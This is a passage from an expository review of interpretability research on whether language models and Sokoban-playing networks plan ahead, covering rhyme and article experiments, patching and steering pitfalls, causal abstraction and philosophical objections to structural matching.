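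Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. Some of the new lines lead naturally to that word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Other lines are more forced, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends on "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

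The 70% figure measures what the model did with planned words that researchers gave it, not how often it had planned words of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, their transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may have improvised.

At least one other model improvised on the same couplet. Nainani and colleagues gave it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features in the model that met their criteria for planning. The "habit" features mattered only at the last step, when features for the sound of the ending combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab".

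The same model did sometimes plan when writing programs. One task was to sort a list of records by their second element, which programmers write as "1" because they count from 0. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without giving a rule, and the program failed its test. The feature thus influenced both the "1" and the earlier comma, which is needed only if a rule follows.

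### The line break in three model families

Ma and Rui provide the clearest comparison of the two kinds of evidence because they used probes and patching on the same task. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on another 200. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. The gap in accuracy generally grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. By this measure, all three families carry information about the rhyme at the line break.

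For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the first prompt, replaced the activation at one position with that from the second prompt, and let the model finish the couplet 20 times for each pair. They then counted how often the new line rhymed with the word in the second prompt. The table gives the results for the largest models and the next-largest Gemma, with the activations of every layer replaced at the chosen position.

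| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break contains the rhyme, but changing it there has almost no effect. Ma and Rui found that the line break steers the ending only in Gemma-3-27B.

Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers this happens. In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme and patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect of the last word drops sharply and that of the line break rises, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. The line break's effect peaks at layer 33, where 63% of the newly written lines took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%).

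They traced the handoff to five attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through these heads. Ma and Rui replaced only the activation at the last word and recorded each head's resulting output at the line break. They then reran the original prompt, substituting only those recorded outputs. Substituting the outputs of the top five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Patching randomly chosen heads or the MLPs at the line break had no effect.

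Five pairs of prompts are a small sample, and the results for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Layer 33 was also the best layer on those same five pairs, and reporting the best layer tends to exaggerate the peak. But when Ma and Rui steered the model at the line break, using ten rhyme schemes and many more prompts, it used the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. So the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others.

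The experiment also controlled for general disruption. Replacing an activation with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme. However, Ma and Rui report these controls for the last word rather than the line break. They also scored only the rhyme, and the prompts they list already include the first words of the second line. Their results therefore concern how the model picks its ending, and do not show whether it chooses the earlier words to lead up to that ending.

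### Twenty-three models and a disagreement about planning

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they took the average activation over first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average over first lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer and one position. They did this for 20 pairs of rhymes and tested each pair on first lines they had not used to compute the averages.

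Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two research groups therefore agree that the line break matters in Gemma3 27B and that the Qwen3 and Llama models they tested depend on the last word instead.

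Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, while Ma and Rui write that the other models simply refer back to the rhyme word throughout. The disagreement is over what a successful intervention at the last word shows. In an early layer, the activation at "fright" mostly represents the word "fright", so changing it is much like editing the prompt to read "fear". Even a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would then refer back to "fear" and rhyme with it. Of the five successful last-word patches that Ma and Rui print, four are at layers 0 to 2 and the other is at layer 10. An effect at the last word is therefore weak evidence that a model has chosen an ending in advance, unless the intervention also changes the words in between to suit the new ending.

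Maar and colleagues have some evidence of that kind. Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" and would be a strange way to approach "sing".

In the same model, two attention heads accounted for most of the change. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the model's preference between the two continuations. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but contributed significantly only at certain points, usually late in the second line.

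### Choosing "an" for an accountant

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler kind of planning in Qwen-3 models, the choice between "a" and "an" in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose features they studied, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

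For each example, they looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. A feature qualified if it raised the score of the noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. They then ran four tests:

- **Ablation.** Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero. The model became less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct, but "a" was hardly affected. This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a reason to depart from it.
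- **Boosting.** Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they made the features five times as active. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.
- **Random features.** They altered the same number of other features that were active at "is". Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help. The improvement therefore depended on which features they boosted.
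- **Direct effects.** The "accountant" direction might happen to point partly towards "an", so that boosting it raised the score of "an" without any planning. To check this, they boosted the features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped.

The last test suggests that much of the effect passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The model represents "accountant", and this representation activates a feature that promotes "an".

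Maar and colleagues checked whether steering changes a later word by changing an earlier one. They told Gemma3 27B that there had been 7 keys and 4 were lost, and asked how many were left. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before giving the number. When they steered at the question mark towards the answer "1", the model wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. But when they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". So for this question, the steering must have changed the number by some route other than the verb. On most other questions, steering had little effect on the number.

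### Whether the words lead up to the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and inserted features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, while it normally rhymes in about 60%. In the larger models, the words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

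To test whether these changes helped, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and the steered one, then asked the model to finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the words changed by the earlier steering did not make that rhyme easier to reach.

Maar and colleagues tested this differently. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every". They then asked the model for a last word, without steering. Without the first line, a model should favour a rhyme with "brick" only if the remaining words suggest one. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines that the models had written under steering gave similar results.

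Both studies include Qwen3, so the choice of models doesn't explain this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model chose the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues' test has a different weakness, because a model that improvises may carry on until a rhyming word fits and end the line there. Cutting off the last word then leaves a phrase that suits the rhyme, even though the model did not build the phrase for that purpose.

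Hanna and Ameisen's tracing suggests that Qwen3 starts the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features activate and seem to make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed them, rhyming accuracy in the larger models fell below 20%. This mechanism would also explain why Ma and Rui found that patching the line break has no effect in Qwen3, since the model goes back to the first line when it needs the rhyme.

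### When an intervention creates its own effect

An intervention can change the output without revealing much about ordinary runs, partly because it may produce activations that the model would never compute by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, patching individual coordinates will eventually produce such activations. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates and always fall within a distance of 1 from their average, (0, 0). Two normal runs give (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of the first run into the second gives (0.9, 0.9). Each value occurs in normal runs, but the combination never does, because it is about 1.27 from the average.

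Steering can push activations far outside their usual range. When Hanna and Ameisen made the "near end of line" features five times as active, the models sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Researchers can tell from such nonsense that something has gone wrong, but an unusual activation could also produce a fluent line, which would give them no sign of the problem.

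Makelov and colleagues describe a less obvious problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Researchers often patch a single direction instead of the whole vector, and this can open a pathway that the model was not using. In a minimal version of the problem, an activation again has two coordinates:

- The first coordinate is +1 in poems that rhyme on "night" and −1 in poems that rhyme on "day", but later layers ignore it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected.
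- Later layers would respond to the second coordinate, but it is 0 in every poem. They call this direction dormant.

Neither coordinate explains the model's rhymes. Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal between them,

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\,1).$$

The "night" activation is (1, 0), and its component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The "day" activation is (−1, 0), and its component is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. To give the "day" run the component from the "night" run, the researcher has to add $\sqrt{2}\,v$, which is (1, 1):

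$$(-1,\,0) + (1,\,1) = (0,\,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. If this causes later layers to produce "night", the researcher will appear to have found the direction that controls the rhyme. Replacing the whole vector exposes the mistake. This changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but later layers don't use the first coordinate, so the rhyme stays the same.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which a model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. A larger effect from a part than from the whole is a reason to suspect that the direction isn't genuine, but it isn't proof, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect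 than the whole state did.

Wu and colleagues replied to this criticism in 2024. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, they argued that such effects can still be meaningful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that they disputed how common the problem is in practice. For a single claim about a plan, whether the problem occurred in that case matters more than how common it is. Researchers can check this by patching the whole state at the same place. Checking the size of the change is not enough because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, patching one direction can open a dormant pathway even when the change is no larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

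Ma and Rui replaced the whole state at the line break, so their result cannot be an illusion of exactly this kind. But the altered run combined a first line ending on "fright" with the line-break state from a poem about fear, a combination that would not occur naturally. They leave open whether Gemma-3-27B uses the state at the line break in ordinary runs or responds to it only after a patch.

Maar and colleagues prevented later positions in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked but still did well when either was available. However, the words before the rhyme pointed to the rhyme most strongly when the model could attend to both. This suggests that the model normally makes some use of the line break but does not depend on it, because it can get the rhyme from the last word instead. A researcher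 who ablated only the line break might have concluded that the model never used it.

Steering can also give a model a plan that it would not otherwise have had. For example, Lindsey and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku end a line about a bot on "green" by adding the feature for that word. This shows that the model can write towards a word once the feature for that word is active. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about the original couplet, because the "rabbit" feature was already active there.

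### A word waiting to be said

A feature that passes all these checks is active in ordinary runs, and suppressing it removes the ending without damaging the rest of the line. But it might still represent only a word, or just a sound, that the model holds until there is a place to write it.

In couplets, a model's state at the line break often seems to carry information about the rhyme sound more than about a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to make models end a line on "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. The two words rhyme, so information about the rhyme alone could not favour one over the other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did.

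Other features do stand for particular words. Hanna and Ameisen found some in Qwen-3 that were active shortly before a rhyme and promoted a single word. They boosted these features while the models continued simple children's stories, which gave the models no reason to plan for those words. Sometimes the model prepared for the word, as in "She saw a cat in the night", or a character who "had a recurring dream". At other times it only inserted the word, as when steering towards "day" led to "a day when all the day of day day day". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to suit it.

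The features for "accountant" and similar nouns behaved similarly. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted them in the children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom wrote "a" or "an" before it. In the original sentence, "Someone who handles financial records is" already needs an article next, so the feature only has to influence which one the model writes. Whether the feature works as part of a plan therefore depends on activity in the rest of the network at the time.

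To test whether a model plans for a later word, researchers can replace the planned word with another and check whether the earlier words change to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen did this in Chinese, which requires a particular measure word between a number and a noun, roughly as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". They replaced the features for the planned noun in one sentence with those for the planned noun in another. The most successful model then wrote the measure word for the new noun in 52% of cases. They used only ten sentences, but the test is a good one because a feature that merely made the noun more likely should not change the measure word before it.

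A model that chooses a measure word or an article to suit a later word is preparing with a single word, whereas the household robot's plan has several steps and a condition. A "ladder" state could pass every test so far if it caused the model to write "ladder", even if an unrelated habit made the robot fetch the key.

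## Testing whether the internal states share the plan's structure

The equations for the ladder errand specify which parts of the plan depend on which others. Researchers test whether a model's internal states depend on one another in the same way by changing a state in the network, making the corresponding change in the equations, and checking whether the network and the equations still agree.

### Causal abstraction

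*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory behind this comparison, which relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one. Here the detailed model is the network, $N$, whose variables are its activations. The simpler one is the plan, $P$, with the five variables $G$ (the goal), $S$ (the shed is already open), $K$ (fetch the key), $O$ (open the shed) and $L$ (go for the ladder). A function $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network into values for these variables. Another function, $\omega$, translates a change to the network into a change to the plan, such as setting $S$ to 1.

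The plan is an abstraction of the network if, for every change $i$ that has a translation,

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(N_i)) = \text{Solve}(P_{\omega(i)})$$

"Solve" means running a model until all its variables have values. On the left side of the equation, researchers change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, they translate the change and run the plan. Both sides must give the same five values. Suppose they set the network's shed state to "open" while the robot still has its goal. The plan then gives $K=0$, $O=0$ and $L=1$. If the robot fetches the key anyway, the left side has $K=1$ and the equation fails.

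Geiger and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which each variable of the plan has its own group of network variables and no two groups overlap. Without this condition, $\tau$ might read both $G$ and $K$ from the same activations, and nobody could change them separately. The translation doesn't use network variables outside the groups, which in the robot's controller might include those that determine how politely it words its answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version with a third function, for inputs. The robot example needs one because the network's input is a request in English, while the plan starts from values of $G$ and $S$.

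### Alignment maps

Since models tend to spread a concept over many neurons, researchers can rarely assign separate neurons to $G$ and $S$. They first apply an alignment map, $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites an activation vector $h$ in new coordinates:

$$\phi(h) = (z_G,\ z_S,\ z_K,\ z_O,\ z_L,\ z_{\text{rest}})$$

Each variable of the plan gets its own block of coordinates, and the last block holds everything the plan leaves out. In practice, the blocks may come from different layers or text positions.

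A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues, relabelled here for the robot, shows why the map matters. Two neurons store $G$ and $S$, but on axes tilted by 20°:

$$y_1 = G\cos 20^\circ + S\sin 20^\circ \qquad y_2 = -G\sin 20^\circ + S\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs 1 only if both facts hold, which is when the robot can go straight for the ladder. To do this, it computes whether $1.28\,y_1 + 0.60\,y_2$ equals 2.

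With the goal and a shut shed, the two neurons' values are (0.94, −0.34). With an open shed and no goal, they are (0.34, 0.94). A researcher might try to represent an open shed in the first run by copying in the second neuron's value from the second run. This gives (0.94, 0.94), the sum is 1.77, and the output stays at 0. The researcher might then conclude that the shed doesn't affect the output. But rotating both original vectors back by 20° gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and copying the second coordinate then gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward gives (1.28, 0.60), and the output changes to 1.

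Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three types of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map rotates or reflects the whole space, and a non-linear map can bend it. They prove that a map of unlimited flexibility can make almost any network appear to match any algorithm, so the choice of map matters.

### Interchange interventions and the search for a map

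Given a map, researchers can test one variable of the plan at a time by swapping its block between runs. This is an interchange intervention. For $S$, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a base request, in which the user needs to reach the gutter and the shed is shut.
2. Run it on a source request, in which the shed is open.
3. Apply $\phi$ to the activations of both runs.
4. Replace the base run's $z_S$ with the source run's, leaving the other blocks alone.
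5. Convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the base run continue.
6. Give $S$ its source value in the plan's equations, and compare the plan's prediction with what the model does.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the plan's prediction the counterfactual label. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the model's output matches this label.

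Nobody knows the right rotation for a real model in advance, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. Researchers decide how many coordinates each variable gets and start with an arbitrary rotation. They carry out swaps on many pairs of runs and adjust the rotation to make the predicted outputs more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed. They then measure accuracy on new pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, extended the search to learn the number of coordinates too, so researchers don't have to try different sizes by hand.

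One of the first experiments used a network that judged whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". The search found a part of the activations that behaved exactly like a variable for "entails", but this part broke down into separate representations of the two words. The network might therefore have been only storing the words at that point, and computing the relation later. In another network, which judged whether two objects were equal, the representation of equality could not be broken down into representations of the objects.

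Researchers could make the same mistake about the robot's plan. In ordinary runs, $G$ and $S$ determine $K$, so a block that seems to represent "fetch the key" might really represent "the shed is shut". Researchers can separate the two by copying the block from a run with an open shed into a run with a shut one. In either case, the robot should skip the key. If the block represents $S$, the robot should still go for the ladder. If it represents $K$, the robot should give up on the ladder, because the model still represents the shed as shut and has no way to open it.

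### Swapping in an open shed

Swapping in "shed already open" is a good test of the stated plan because it should remove the steps of getting the key and opening the shed but keep the trip for the ladder. Neither a state that represents only the word "ladder" nor damage that disrupts the whole errand could produce this pattern.

If the user needs the ladder in both runs, the swap can't show whether the block carries the goal as well as the state of the shed. A source run in which the user needs the rake would show this, because the robot would go for the rake if the block carried the goal. Researchers should also score the commands that the model gives before the robot's camera shows the door. Once the robot reaches a shut door, a competent model will send it back for the key, whatever the researchers did to the model's activations.

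Suppose researchers carry out 200 swaps. The plan predicts no change in 80 of them, for example because the shed was open in both runs, and a change in the other 120.

| Plan's prediction | Swaps | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Change | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| All swaps | 200 | 118 | 59% |

The overall score of 59% is weak evidence about whether the model follows the condition. Swapping a block that the model never uses would leave every run unchanged, which would match all 80 swaps that should change nothing and none of the 120 that should change something, for a score of 40%. The score also depends on the mix of pairs. With 150 swaps that should change nothing and 50 that should change something, the same model would score 80%. The relevant figure for the plan is the 35% score on the 120 swaps that should change something, which has a 95% interval of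 about 27% to 44%.

The swaps may also fail in different ways. Suppose the robot still fetched the key in 50 of the 78 mismatched swaps from the second group. The model may not use this block, or it may have read the state of the shed from another copy, perhaps by attending to the user's words again. Swapping the block at more positions would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the robot dropped the whole errand in another 20. The block would then seem to include part of the goal, or the swap may have disrupted the model more generally. Neither result fits the claim that this block is the plan's $S$, though the model might still represent $S$ elsewhere.

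According to Geiger and colleagues, a score for how closely a plan describes a network depends on three choices: how to measure the difference between two outcomes, how often to test each change, and how to combine the results into one number. Most studies take an average. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to use the largest mismatch instead, which would suit a plan such as "delete the files only if the tests pass". An average over a thousand swaps could look excellent even if the model deleted the files every time the tests failed.

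### Order, recombination and loss

The equations leave out the order of the steps, so researchers need to test it separately. If they swap in the state for "shed open" after the robot has fetched the key, the model should skip only the step of opening the shed. They can also copy the state for "key in hand" from late in one run to the start of another. If the model tracks its progress, it should then send the robot to the shed. The insertion should make no difference if the model follows a fixed sequence, even though the robot would normally carry out the steps in the right order.

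Recombination tests whether the parts work in arrangements that the researchers did not record. Suppose the same shed contains a hedge trimmer, so that $G$ now has to specify a tool. Researchers start from a run with the ladder and a shut shed. They replace the goal with one from a run about the trimmer, and the state of the shed with one from a run in which it was open. The robot should go straight to the shed for the trimmer. A model with a separate routine for each combination of tool and door would have no independent parts to swap, and would probably fail. The test applies the mirror constraint, which requires one shared state wherever the plan reuses one step.

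Researchers can also test for selective loss by disabling the "key" state. The robot should then stop fetching the key for both the ladder and the trimmer, but still bring the rake from the back door. Two separate states in the same layer could produce the same pattern, so this result is stronger evidence if the model has also passed the recombination test.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

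No published study has run all of these tests on a language model's stated plan. The most complete accounts of an internal plan come from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network called a DRC. They trained it with rewards for progress, without building in a model of what each move does. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

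Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this network would consist of facts about individual squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. A probe given only the network's 32 numbers for one square did far better than a probe trained on the picture of the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour better, as expected if it was using the time to improve them.

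To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type.

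| What the researchers redirected | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The route of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their results varied widely from one set to the next. More seriously, the researchers added the "never" vectors again at every move, which might have turned the agent away from the short route one square at a time. But in the examples they show, the whole decoded plan switched to the long route, including squares they had not altered.

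### How the Sokoban network extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another DRC network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, a grid of values covering the whole board. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying parts of paths.

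When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the 59. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe's directions. For agent movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes' use of channels that only correlate with the plan.

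They then traced how the network builds a path. Its first layers activate path channels on squares next to boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, which they call plan extension kernels, copy this activity to the next square in the channel's direction. Paths therefore grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Weaker kernels pass activity to a channel for another direction, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

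Walls produce negative values, which stop a path from growing. The same kernels carry these values back along the path, erasing its last steps and leaving room for an alternative. The researchers tested this in a level where the search ran into a wall, by making the negative values there positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, this change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in those for imminent moves. Negative values have other uses in the channels for imminent moves, which may explain the lower figure.

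If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another on the square where the routes diverge, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

The network also keeps moves in order. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and another later has to cross it going down. A channel for distant moves holds "down" well in advance, while the channel for imminent moves holds "right" and blocks "down". Once the first box has passed, "down" moves into the channel for imminent moves. The order therefore depends on an identifiable mechanism that researchers could disable.

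A plausible description of a planner can fit most of its behaviour and still be wrong. The network takes whichever route connects first. This is usually the shortest one, because short routes need fewer extensions, so "compare the routes and choose the shorter" would also fit most ordinary games. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each lacked its last two squares, the network took the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it took the shorter.

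The researchers also used the account to repair a failure. The network could solve a zigzag puzzle only up to 15 squares wide, because activity faded along long paths. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 extended this to 25 squares. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained separately. But they could not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

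The studies show that a network can contain states with the structure of a plan, but because these agents do not state their plans, the studies cannot show that such states match a stated plan. The network's design also made the plan easier to find, because each square of the board has its own place in memory, whereas a transformer has no such place for the key or the shed.

### Several steps inside a language model

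Researchers have established short chains of dependence between internal states in language models. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas active between the question and the answer, Austin. Replacing those features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the middle step affected the last one as a two-step description predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt researchers tested, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

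*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sequences in models that reason without writing. Li and colleagues applied two methods, Coconut and CODI, to three language models with up to 4 billion parameters, and gave each model six unwritten steps. In Coconut, the model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of producing a word. In CODI, the model also learns to imitate the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning.

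The researchers first replaced one step at a time with zeros and counted how often the answer changed. On arithmetic problems, several of the models changed their answers in at least 10% to 20% of cases. On common-sense questions, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The most important step was often in the middle. The models could answer many common-sense questions correctly after only the first few steps, while further steps continued to help with arithmetic.

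To find out how the steps depend on one another, Li and colleagues altered step $t$ and asked for the answer early, at a later step $s$. They measured how far the probabilities $p^{(s)}$ for the correct answer's tokens had shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } \text{KL}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{unaltered}}\ \|\ p^{(s)}_{\text{step } t \text{ altered}}\right)$$

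In models that wrote their reasoning, the strongest influences ran mostly from each step to the next. In the models with unwritten steps, many of the strongest influences ran from an early step to a much later one, and in Coconut they often ran directly to the last step.

Li and colleagues conclude that influence in these models often bypasses intermediate steps. Their measurement doesn't quite show this, because a change to step 1 also passes through steps 2 to 5 before it reaches step 6. It could travel along the whole chain in a form that has little effect on an early answer. Researchers could check by altering step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values. If step 6 still changed, some of the influence must have bypassed those steps.

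A direct link from an early step to a late one would not by itself contradict a stated plan. In the ladder plan, the goal influences the last step both directly and through the key. The plan would be wrong if the last step depended on the goal alone. Li and colleagues' graphs cannot settle questions like this, because they show how strongly one step affects another but not what either step represents. Zeroing a step may also produce activations that the model would never compute on its own.

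Li and colleagues' last experiment tested when a model settles on an answer. They chose yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts, and measured its preference at each step in two ways. When they scored "yes" and "no" as answers in a fixed template, one was usually well ahead from the first steps. When they decoded the internal state in a separate context, both answers kept considerable support until the last step, where support for the weaker one dropped sharply. The model may therefore retain internal support for the other answer after its output has begun to favour one. But Li and colleagues only measured this support and did not alter it, so the model may already have stopped using it.

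## When a structural match proves nothing

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must choose how to pair activations with the plan's variables. If they can choose freely enough, they can find a match even in a network that has no plan. Philosophers had already encountered this problem, first in a dispute about physics and later in one about minds and computers.

### Any collection can have any structure

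In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that physics can reveal only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that physics would then reveal almost nothing about that world.

Newman used "structure" in Russell's sense. Two collections have the same structure if someone can pair their members so that a relation holds between two members of one collection exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, one can draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other. The drawing then has the same structure as the group, even though dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

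The drawing is informative because we know that its lines stand for acquaintance. If we knew only that *some* relation connects these people in this pattern, we would know nothing about them except how many there are. Newman showed why with four objects, *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a pattern that links one object to each of the other three. In Russell's logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, so we can define one that holds only between *a* and *α*, *a* and *β*, and *a* and *γ*. The four objects then have the required structure, whatever they are, and the same method works for any pattern in any collection of the right size.

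Such a relation looks like a cheat because it is only a list of pairs. Newman considered allowing only "real" relations, but he found a real one that links the same pairs, namely that the letters naming the two objects come from different alphabets. To exclude it, Russell would have had to say which relations are important, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations about which nothing else is known. He concluded that we must know directly what the relation is, and suggested causal closeness between events as a candidate. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) argues that the objection reduces our knowledge to the number of objects on only one reading of Russell's theory. On another reading, we know how the relations are arranged, which is far from trivial.

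The objection also applies to a claim that four features in a model have the structure of a four-step plan. The features might be related by the order in which they become active, by the similarity of their directions or by cause and effect, and a researcher who could pick any relation would always find one that fits. Causal abstraction avoids this by requiring the relation to be dependence under intervention, but researchers who use it still have to specify what counts as a state.

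### A stone that runs an errand

Putnam proposed that mental states are functional states but later rejected the idea. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

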